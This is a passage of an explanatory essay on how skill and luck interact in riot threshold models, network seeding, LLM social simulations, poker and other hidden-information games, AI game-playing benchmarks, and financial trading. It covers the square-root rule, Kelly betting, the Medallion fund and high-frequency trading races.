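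Granovetter supposed that thresholds across a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and that each crowd in the square is a random sample of a hundred people. In 37 per cent of crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14 per cent, one person riots and nobody follows. If a campaign recruits a few members of the crowd to riot whatever the others do, a calculation from the same assumptions gives the following chances.

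| Recruits | At least half the crowd riots | Everyone riots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 3% |
| 5, chosen at random | 51% | 15% |
| 8, chosen at random | 69% | 22% |
| 5, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's threshold | 66% | 53% |

The best people to recruit are the most reluctant, because the others might have joined anyway. If the campaign only needs half the crowd, perfect knowledge of everyone's threshold is worth about three extra recruits. But reluctant people are probably harder to persuade. If each takes more than 1.6 times as much effort as an average recruit, the campaign would do better to choose people at random.

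Knowledge helps far more if the campaign needs everyone. It would need about 23 randomly chosen recruits to have an even chance of success, while five well-chosen recruits would give it a slightly better chance than that. As with the driver nodes of a network, the value of knowledge depends on how demanding the goal is.

Studies of networks have reached similar results. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds simulated the spread of opinions through groups in which some people influenced far more others than average. Under most of the conditions they tried, large changes depended less on these influential people than on whether there were enough easily influenced people to pass the change on. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi found that starting from a few more people chosen at random could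 match starting from those chosen with the best possible knowledge of the network. This supports the view that unpredictability narrows a smarter strategist's advantage, since a slightly larger budget can replace a great deal of analysis.

Choosing the first adopters at random works best when a single contact is enough to pass something on, as with a piece of news. It works less well when people need to see several others act first. In a simple model, a thousand people form a ring. Each knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts a new habit once two of those four have. Two neighbours who start together will convert the whole ring. Two people chosen at random will do so less than 1 per cent of the time, because they rarely have an acquaintance in common. It takes about fourteen randomly chosen starters to have an even chance of converting the ring.

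Even here, the clever campaign only has to recruit two people who know each other, which it can do without a map of the ring. Field experiments in India by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues suggest that useful knowledge of this kind can be easy to get. The researchers asked villagers who among them was good at spreading news, and information given to the people named spread further than information given to villagers chosen at random. In another example, researchers working to prevent bullying in schools identified and recruited the students whom others looked to for guidance on how to behave. Farmer and colleagues recommend this kind of targeting as a model for climate campaigns.

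These results suggest that a strategist who asks good questions has an advantage over one who doesn't. They give less support to the idea that an exceptional intelligence would find hidden points of leverage, because the villagers already knew who the gossips were.

### Whether researchers see too many tipping points

Manjana Milkoreit argued in *Social Tipping Points Everywhere?* (2023) that researchers use the term too freely, often for changes they have not shown to be abrupt, self-reinforcing and hard to reverse. Robert Kopp and colleagues have since objected that talk of tipping points lumps together very different processes, in both climate and society, and can distract from urgent action.

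Farmer and colleagues describe the moment when solar power becomes cheaper than fossil fuels as a tipping point, though its cost fell at a fairly steady rate for decades. A buyer who needs electricity at night will not switch just because solar is cheaper during the day, and different buyers will find it worth switching at different times. So even if each buyer switches abruptly, the economy as a whole can change gradually.

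Historical examples are also subject to selection bias, because historians study the small groups that changed a country and seldom study similar groups that did not. Granovetter's argument implies that the two kinds of group may have been almost identical, so we can learn little from a list of successes about how to repeat them. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their four examples came from deliberate use of complex-systems theory, so the examples can't confirm their claim that the theory would help people find more such interventions.

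Defenders of the idea can reasonably reply that tipping points do exist, at least in laboratories, where a threshold model can predict them quite accurately. They can also reply that an intervention can be worthwhile without a sharp threshold if feedback amplifies its effect. Farmer and colleagues defined their intervention points broadly enough to include such cases. *Sensitive intervention points* (Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking interventions by their likely impact, their risks and how easy they are to carry out. Promising interventions included investment in clean technologies whose costs have consistently fallen and stricter disclosure of financial risks from climate change. A government can use such a ranking without knowing where any tipping point lies.

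The replies are reason enough to look for feedback loops, but not to be confident that a strategist could predict which small push will transform a society, or when.

### Searching in a simulated society

A strategist who can't experiment on a real society could test thousands of interventions on a simulated one. Researchers now build these simulations from large language models, with each copy of a model simulating one person. The simulations can help find small interventions with large effects only if the results depend more on the intervention than on incidental details of the simulation.

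Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds against each other. They cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the researchers described the players' character plainly, but only 23.0 per cent when the same character was described in a more elaborate style. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the change of wording shifted cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points. Playing against a copy also magnified the effect of wording in two of the other three model families, but reduced it in the remaining one.

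In a second simulation, a hundred agents posted and replied on a social network. With GPT-5.2, rewriting the agents' descriptions in prose changed how strongly they kept to others with similar views by 0.194, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the number of posts the network recommended to them, which a real company could do, changed it by 0.001. Someone searching this simulated society for leverage points could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a real one, much as a search for ways to reduce rainfall exploited the errors of a weather model.

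Changing how often agents became active held up better, with a clear effect of between 0.068 and 0.108 on the same scale in all four model families. A careful strategist could therefore keep only interventions that work across several models and several ways of describing the same people. That would remove many false discoveries, but Ye and colleagues point out that a stable simulation can still behave differently from real people.

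## Skill and luck in poker and other games of hidden information

Skill is easier to distinguish from luck in poker than in a campaign, because poker players play the same game thousands of times, while nobody can rerun a society. Poker players face unpredictability from both the order of the cards, which nobody controls, and the choices of opponents, who hide their cards and try to mislead.

### How long skill takes to show

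In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. Players often measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). If the standard deviation of the player's results over 100 hands is 100 big blinds, the effect of luck over that many hands is typically twenty times as large as the player's edge.

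Call the edge per block of 100 hands $e$ and the standard deviation per block $s$. After $n$ blocks, the better player's expected lead is $ne$. Luck grows more slowly, because good and bad runs partly cancel, and its standard deviation is only $s\sqrt{n}$. The chance that the better player is ahead is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{ne}{s\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{e\sqrt{n}}{s}\right),$$

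where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Hands played | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% |

The square-root relationship makes small edges slow to detect. A player with half the edge needs four times as many hands to have the same chance of being ahead. The same relationship also makes small edges valuable to anyone who can use them often enough, which is why some traders make many small bets.

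Researchers comparing players can reduce the effect of luck instead of playing more hands. A method called AIVAT estimates how much the cards and other random events helped each player, then subtracts that amount from the result. Provost and colleagues say it cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs about a tenth as many hands.

### What the weaker player should do

The weaker player is ahead after $n$ hands with probability $1 - \Phi(e\sqrt{n}/s)$, where $e$ is the stronger player's average gain per hand and $s$ is the standard deviation of the result per hand. This probability rises towards one half as $n$ falls or $s$ rises, so the weaker player should first try to shorten the match. Someone who loses an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands has a 31 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands, but a 48 per cent chance after 100.

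If the match length is fixed, the weaker player can raise the variance by playing bigger pots. Doubling $s$ has the same effect as cutting the match to a quarter of its length. Over 10,000 hands, it raises the weaker player's chance from 31 to 40 per cent. Even if playing this way raised the average loss from 5 to 8 big blinds per 100 hands, the chance would still be about 34 per cent. The gain would disappear only at an average loss of 10.

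Roulette is a more extreme example, with the casino as the stronger player. A gambler has 100 chips, wants 200, and bets on red at a wheel with a single zero. The gambler succeeds 48.6 per cent of the time by staking everything on one spin, but less than 0.5 per cent of the time by betting one chip at a time until reaching 200 or running out.

A weaker player who can decide when to stop does better still. If the player who loses 5 big blinds per 100 hands has unlimited money and an opponent who never leaves, the player has about a 90 per cent chance of being 100 big blinds ahead at some point and can leave then as the winner. This doesn't make the game profitable, because in the other 10 per cent of cases the losses grow without limit. But leaving the table ahead is weak evidence of having played better.

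A player who is behind sometimes does better to avoid risk. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, describe how prizes affect strategy at the World Series of Poker, an annual set of tournaments in Las Vegas. About 90 per cent of entrants win nothing. In a typical tournament, the player in 100th place received about $3,000 and the winner $571,000. Since most of the money goes to the top finishers, a player who wants to make money over many tournaments should accept a high risk of early elimination. But when only a few more players have to drop out before everyone left wins a prize, players with few chips may do best to play very cautiously. Players with many chips can then bully them.

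### A coin that nobody can outwit

In all these examples, the weaker player is still more likely to lose than to win, or risks a ruinous loss. In some games, though, a weaker player can remove the disadvantage completely.

In *matching pennies*, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One wins a penny if they match, and the other wins it if they differ. Suppose one player tosses a fair coin, and the opponent chooses heads with probability $q$. The probability of a match is

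$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $q$ is. The opponent may be a superintelligence that has studied every game the coin-tosser ever played. As long as it can't predict or see the coin, it will win half the time on average. No other result supports the narrowing view so strongly, because here unpredictability reduces the smarter player's edge to exactly zero, however long the match.

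Tossing a coin protects a player but gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's bias. Against an opponent who chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, a player who wants to match could win 60 per cent of games by always choosing heads, while the coin-tosser wins only 50 per cent. But a player who always chooses heads is easy to beat once the opponent notices.

Game theorists call a pair of strategies an *equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the players are in equilibrium when both toss fair coins. In any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against every opponent. In two-player poker, someone who follows such a strategy exactly and takes each seat equally often can't lose on average to anyone, before any house fee.

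The guarantee depends on the rules staying fixed. It fails if the smarter player can look at the coin, change what the players are competing for, or act before the other has time to toss, as commanders try to do in war. It also doesn't generally hold with three or more players, because two of them can harm the third even without meaning to.

### Why a coin is not enough in poker

Provost and colleagues tested several simple strategies against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program that closely approximates an equilibrium. Choosing at random among the possible actions lost about 285 big blinds per 100 hands, while folding whenever possible lost only 65. Random play, which makes a player unbeatable at matching pennies, is therefore far worse in poker than always folding.

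A simplified last round of betting shows why. The pot holds 100 chips. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the caller has something in between. If the bettor bets 100, the caller must risk 100 to win 200. Calling breaks even if exactly one bet in three is a bluff. If the bettor bluffs half the time, the caller can gain an average of 50 chips per bet by always calling. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller can always fold, and the unbeatable hands win nothing extra. The caller also has to mix calls and folds. A bluff risks 100 to win 100, so the caller should call half the time to make bluffing break even.

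These proportions change with the size of the bet. If the bettor bets 200, two bets in five should be bluffs, and the caller should call only a third of the time. The proportions also depend on which hands each player is likely to hold. Those likelihoods depend on all the earlier betting, and in turn on how both players would have played other hands. Changing how often a player makes one decision can change the value of many others (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*), so players can't work out the right frequencies one at a time. The full game of two-player no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{164}$ possible positions, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026).

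Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. The first is choosing an action that an equilibrium player would never take, which loses money even against an opponent who makes no attempt to exploit it. The second is choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies, which loses money only if the opponent notices. Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies allow only the second kind, so players of any skill break even on average against an equilibrium player. In poker, weak players also make the first kind, so they lose to an equilibrium player on average.

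How much any player can win from an opponent, however intelligent the player, is limited by how far the opponent's play is from equilibrium. Someone who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand in forced bets, so no one can win more than 75 big blinds per 100 hands from them. GTO Wizard AI won about 65, presumably because it folded some weak hands even though its opponent would always have folded. It doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it misses some of the profit that a player who studied them could make.

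### How much luck there is among human players

Levitt and Miles looked for skill in the 2010 World Series of Poker, which had 57 tournaments and 32,496 players. Before looking at the results, they used rankings and records from earlier years to identify 720 players as highly skilled. Over 8,850 tournament entries, these players made an average return of 30.5 per cent on their entry fees, while the other players lost an average of 15.6 per cent. The biggest tournament, the Main Event, accounted for over a third of the money. Without it, the skilled players gained 9.8 per cent and the others lost 13.8 per cent.

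Yet Levitt and Miles found that in a single tournament, a skilled player finished higher than another entrant only 54.9 per cent of the time. They could compare two players only if at least one of them won a prize. A small difference in finishing position can produce a large difference in returns because so much of the money goes to the winner.

The same prize structure makes the returns very noisy. Levitt and Miles call the gap between the groups highly significant, but a rough calculation from their reported spread of prizes suggests it is only about twice as large as chance would typically produce. The 311 previous tournament winners among the 720 lost 14.3 per cent. Either winning a past tournament is a poor sign of skill, or more than 3,600 entries were too few to reveal their skill.

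Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, compared poker with other games. They gave every player an Elo rating, a score that rises after a win and falls after a loss, with larger changes for surprising results. A difference of $d$ rating points means that the stronger player should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

If only luck mattered, everyone would end up with nearly the same rating, so Duersch and colleagues measure skill by the spread of ratings among regular players. For comparison, they replaced half the results in a database of chess games with coin flips.

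| Game | Chance that a player one standard deviation better wins a match | Chance that a player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st | Matches until the player one standard deviation better is ahead with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 83.3% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 72.9% | 99.3% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 56.4% | 79.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 53.6% | 68.6% | 89 |
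| Two-player poker | 53.3% | 66.9% | 105 |
| Crazy eights (two players) | 52.2% | 60.2% | 239 |

The poker figures come from 191,704 online matches, each played until one player had all the chips. The last column is calculated with the square-root rule. A player who wins 53.3 per cent of matches has an edge of 3.3 percentage points over an even chance, and the standard deviation of a single match is 50 points. Duersch and colleagues estimate that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided three out of every four games.

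Their measure shows how much a game's players differ in skill, not how much skill the game rewards. It would class tic-tac-toe as a game of chance because nearly all adults can play it to a draw, although the game involves no chance. A narrow spread in skill among poker players who paid $3.50 to enter doesn't show how much better someone else could play.

Estimates of how many hands it takes for skill to outweigh luck also depend on which players are compared. Duersch and colleagues cite one study that puts the number at about 750. They also cite *Beyond Chance* (2015), whose data include 456 million results of individual players in individual hands. It estimates that a player in the top 1 per cent needs about 1,500 hands to have a 75 per cent chance of beating one in the bottom 1 per cent. The professional in the first table would need about 18,000 hands to reach the same probability.

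Professionals can make a living despite such small edges because they play many games at once and choose weak opponents. In the online poker data, the average gap in strength between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, twice the figure for chess, where players usually face people of similar strength. Stronger poker players are also more likely to buy or collect statistics on how others play. Choosing weaker opponents may therefore help a player more than playing slightly better.

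### Programs that beat champions

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Li and colleagues say it needed over 15 million core-hours of computation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it often bet more than the pot, which top players at the time did not normally do. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm followed it with Pluribus, which outplayed professionals at six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing.

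In the two-player game, Libratus's opponents could in principle have protected themselves by playing an equilibrium strategy, but nobody had been able to work one out. So even when a game has a strategy that fully protects a player against a smarter opponent, whoever comes closer to finding it can have a large advantage.

Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has far more hidden information than poker. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different private hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways. Sokota and colleagues trained their program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars by having it play 163 million games against itself. During a game, the program generates many guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates possible moves against them, and favours the moves that work best across those guesses.

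In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 per cent if a draw counts as half a win. With only 20 games, its long-run score against him could plausibly be anywhere from the low 70s to the high 90s, but equal players would produce a result this one-sided less than once in 3,000 such series. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the world championship that year, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

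Ataraxos also won all four 50-game series against three leading players of Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, in which single games depend more on luck. Sokota and colleagues note that good Stratego players must randomise a great deal, which lets competent players beat top ones more often than they would in chess. Margins between the best humans are therefore very thin. Ataraxos's margin over them shows that they had not reached the limit of skill in the game.

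More hidden information therefore doesn't necessarily mean more luck. By the square-root rule, one game of Stratego between Ataraxos and Niemeijer was about as informative as 60,000 hands played by the poker professional in the first table. Much of that difference may reflect a larger gap in skill.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online war game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the paper's program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The longer match leaves almost no doubt that the program was better. In the shorter match, a program only as skilled as its opponent would do at least that well about 3 times in 100.

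### Language models at the table

Libratus and Ataraxos each learned one game. Researchers have recently tested general-purpose language models at poker, but many of the tests have been too short to rank the models.

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had nine models play only 100 hands each against Slumbot, an older poker program. GPT-5-mini had the best average return and finished well above the larger GPT-5. A model with just 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, also finished well above GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle, a 2025 online tournament between nine chatbots, after about 3,800 hands. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits its consistent play. But if the standard deviation was 100 big blinds per 100 hands, luck would typically have shifted each model's result by about 16 big blinds per 100 hands, or three times a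 strong professional's edge.

The square-root rule can also separate solid test results from doubtful ones. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips in total, with a standard deviation of 715 per tournament. Luck would typically produce a total of 715 × √50, or about 5,060, so its win was about three times that. Grok 4 came second with 3,705 chips, only slightly more than luck would typically produce for that model.

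*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Ten models from the five leading laboratories, all available by February 2026, each played 20,000 hands against every other model, 900,000 hands in total. Each pair played every sequence of cards twice, swapping hands the second time to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9, although a model with nearly the same name had topped the 100-hand test.

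Even GPT-5.2 won only 57 to 76 per cent of its matches, depending on the opponent. The researchers divided play into 100-hand sessions. If each match was one session, a player with a 57 per cent chance of winning a match would be ahead after 20,000 hands about 99 per cent of the time.

Models with higher averages didn't always win more matches. Grok 4 came third overall, averaging 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made most of its profit from large wins against a few of them. Skill also didn't carry over well from one game to another. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but eighth at poker.

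Provost and colleagues tested language models against GTO Wizard AI over 5,000 hands each and used AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. Every model lost, though GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136. Grok 4 lost about 60, which is not clearly better than folding every hand.

The models lose partly because they misread their own cards. GPT-5.3 did so in about 2 per cent of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. The models are also too predictable. When GPT-5.3 reraised before the first shared cards appeared, it nearly always held one of the best hands, so an observant opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI doesn't look for such patterns, and an opponent that did could probably win even more from the models than it did in the test.

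Expert advice closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues had experienced players write rules for about 60 betting situations. Their software picks out the relevant rules before each decision and passes them to the model, which chooses among the reasonable actions. Against GTO Wizard AI, the rules cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7, from 17.0 to 8.7, is less certain because its results with the rules varied more. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker championship in 2018, lost 19.4 to the same opponent.

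In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin (2026) found that training a model on poker improved its style of reasoning but did not make its play accurate enough. Letting it consult a solver, a program that calculates equilibrium strategies, worked much better. A weaker player can therefore get most of the protection of equilibrium play without being able to work it out, but only if allowed to use a solver.

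## Making money from very small edges in financial markets

Traders, like professional poker players, can make a living from a small edge if they bet often enough. But a trader's edge is harder to keep, because prices move when people act on what they know. If everyone expected a $100 share to be worth $110 tomorrow, buyers would bid it up to nearly $110 today. After that, only news that nobody had foreseen would move the price. Prices are therefore hard to forecast largely because so many people try to forecast them, and cleverer competitors make forecasting harder.

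Competition can't remove every edge, though. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it, so people would stop gathering it and prices would no longer reflect it. Trading costs also protect small edges. If most firms pay 0.05 per cent to make a trade, a pricing error of 0.04 per cent is useless to them, but a firm that pays 0.02 per cent can profit from it.

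### Ten thousand slightly better guesses

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed a rule for how small edges add up, which he called the *fundamental law of active management*:

$$IR \approx IC \times \sqrt{BR}.$$

The *information ratio*, $IR$, is an investor's average yearly return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. The *information coefficient*, $IC$, is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and what happens, so 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect foresight. Breadth, $BR$, is the number of independent bets per year. The square root appears because luck partly cancels out over many bets, as it does over many hands of poker.

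If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, a forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.02 with outcomes gets the direction right about 50.6 per cent of the time.

| Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Chance of beating the benchmark in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 98% |

A stock-picker with ten times the skill but only 25 opportunities a year would have a ratio of 0.2 × √25 = 1, half that of the poorer forecaster who can make 10,000 bets.

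This calculation assumes that the bets are independent. *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* (Kraut, Michaud and Michaud, 2005) shows that if a manager's bets depend on a few shared factors, adding more stocks raises the ratio only up to a limit. If the results of each pair of bets have a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,000 bets are equivalent to only about 99 independent ones, and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.2.

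Skill can also vary over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes a better estimate of the information ratio: the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation. With an average coefficient of 0.02 and 10,000 independent bets a year, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.01, giving a ratio of 2, the same as Grinold's rule. If the standard deviation is 0.02 because the forecaster's methods work better in some years than in others, the ratio is only 1.

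### The Medallion fund

The best-known example of this approach is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. According to figures in Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the fund returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year. *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) describes how the finance professor Bradford Cornell tried to explain these returns. Cornell calculated that they would have turned $100 into almost $400 million, while the same sum in the US stock market would have grown to $1,910. Even an investor who knew in advance which months would be bad for stocks, and held government bills in those months, would have ended with $331,288.

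Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, some for up to a week or two. Robert Mercer, who once co-led the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades and that "you can make billions that way". If the bets were independent and each won or lost the same amount, 10,000 of them at that accuracy would give a ratio of expected profit to standard deviation of 1.5. A million would give 15, and even a losing month would be extremely rare. Medallion's trades can't be that independent. Zuckerman recounts that the fund lost about a fifth of its value within days in August 2007, when many similar funds were selling at once.

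Outsiders can't verify much of this. Advisor Perspectives' *Was Renaissance's Success Luck or Skill and Was It Behind Trump's Victory* (2019) notes that Zuckerman cites only "Medallion annual reports; investors" for the returns, although its author believes them. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* puts them at almost 80 per cent a year, perhaps for a different period. Mercer's remark is second-hand and leaves out how much the fund makes when it is right and loses when it is wrong. A trader who is right 50.75 per cent of the time loses money if the average loss is 4 per cent larger than the average gain.

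If the returns are accurate, luck is not a plausible explanation. A fund with an even chance of gaining or losing each year would have 31 good years in a row about once in two billion attempts. But the skill behind the returns may be quite specialised, because Renaissance gets ordinary results when it trades in a different way, even with many of the same advantages. Its two funds for outside investors returned 8.5 and 3.2 per cent in 2018, while Medallion returned 76 per cent. *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that one of the outside funds was up only 2.34 per cent for the year by the end of November 2025.

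### Why the fund stays small

Renaissance has kept Medallion closed to outside money since 1993 and pays out profits to hold the fund at about $10 billion, so Cornell's $400 million is hypothetical. At the same rate, $1 million would have grown to about $4 trillion, 400 times the size of the fund.

A larger fund would have to place larger orders, which push prices against it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses a common estimate of this cost, which is the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of a normal day's trading. Call the volatility $\sigma$, the share $q$ and the value of the trader's forecast $e$. Ignoring other costs, the profit is proportional to

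$$q\,(e - \sigma\sqrt{q}),$$

which is largest when $\sqrt{q} = 2e/3\sigma$.

Suppose that a stock has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, that people trade $1 billion of it a day, and that a forecast is worth 0.05 per cent per trade. The most profitable order is about $280,000, and it earns $46. An order of $625,000 earns nothing, and anything larger loses money. A rival whose forecast is worth twice as much can place an order four times as large and earn eight times the profit, or $370. The better forecaster's lead in profit is much greater than the lead in accuracy, but neither can make unlimited profit from an edge in one stock.

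### How a player with an edge goes broke

A trader also has to decide how much money to risk. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability $p$ and stakes a fraction $f$ of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$, so the average growth rate per bet is

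$$g(f) = p \ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f = 2p - 1$, so a gambler who wins 55 per cent of the time should stake 10 per cent of their money on each bet. Here is what happens to $100 over 200 bets.

| Share staked on each bet | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $212 | $271 |
| 10% | $272 | $732 |
| 20% | $97 | $5,248 |
| 30% | $4 | $36,936 |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few gamblers have extraordinary luck. Most of those who stake 30 per cent lose nearly everything, despite having the same edge as the others.

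Someone who wins 55 per cent of even-money bets but believes the figure is 60 per cent will, under Kelly's rule, stake 20 per cent of their capital each time and typically make no money. Many professionals stake less than the rule suggests because they can't be sure how large their edge is. Staking half as much reduces the growth rate by only about a quarter. Doubling a small edge roughly quadruples the highest achievable growth rate, so a larger edge is very valuable to anyone who can measure it.

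Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel-winning economists, shows the danger of overbetting. It bet that small price gaps between similar investments would close. By early 1998 it had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own, so a fall of about 4 per cent in the value of its holdings would wipe it out. When Russia defaulted that August, frightened investors sold risky assets everywhere, and bets that had seemed independent lost money together. The fund lost most of its capital within weeks, and fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion to prevent a chaotic collapse. The banks later got their money back, so some of the bets were probably sound, but the fund had borrowed too much to wait for them to pay off.

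Borrowing also helped Medallion. Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook the fund's "ample and cheap leverage", which it could get because its returns were so consistent. A firm with many nearly independent bets can safely borrow more than one with a few large bets, so steadier returns also lead to higher profits.

### Races won by millionths of a second

Some traders need hardly any foresight to make money. If the price of a contract on the S&P 500 index jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related investments elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast firms race to buy at the old prices while the sellers race to cancel their offers. Everyone can see the jump and work out what to do, so who wins depends mainly on speed.

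Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they don't show these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They found about 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

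The top three firms won about 55 per cent of races and the top six won 82 per cent. The top six also accounted for 87 per cent of the losses, so they won so often partly because they took part so often, mostly against one another. Their share of wins is therefore weaker support for the widening view than it first appears, even though a minute advantage in speed takes the whole prize in each race. Their advantage over slower traders is clearer. The top six made about 80 per cent of the trades that picked off old prices, by volume, while other traders had posted about 58 per cent of the offers hit in those trades.

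Chance helps the slower firm a little. In about 4 per cent of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers mean that the message processed first is one that arrived slightly later. An exchange could level the contest much further by collecting orders for a brief interval and processing them together, so being a few microseconds faster would no longer matter. The fast firms' advantage therefore depends on the exchange's rules as well as their own ability. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

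### Why most professionals trail the index

Most professional investors have no visible edge. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of actively managed funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79 per cent in 2025. Long-run results are worse in some categories. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of active funds specialising in large, fast-growing US companies survived and beat their index-tracking rivals over ten years, and fewer than 1 per cent did so over twenty years.

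Fees explain only part of this. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* finds that 67 per cent of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the index in 2025 even before fees. Better results don't always reflect skill, either. Only 35 per cent of funds that buy shares in small companies outside the United States trailed their benchmark in the first half of 2026, but Ganti and colleagues point out that these funds could also buy shares in larger foreign companies, which did better.

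Before costs, investors who try to beat the market must together earn the market's return, because index investors earn that return and the two groups together own the whole market. An investor can therefore beat the market only if others fall short of it. Even if every fund manager became twice as clever, the average manager would still fall behind the index after costs.

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate skill from luck in a 2010 study of US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They removed each fund's average outperformance, so that no fund had any skill, and then drew months at random to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. After fees, even the best real funds did little or no better than the luckiest unskilled ones in the simulations. Before fees, the best funds did better than luck would produce, and the worst did worse. Fama and French estimated that true skill varied between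 funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. So some managers have an edge, but investors rarely benefit from it after fees.

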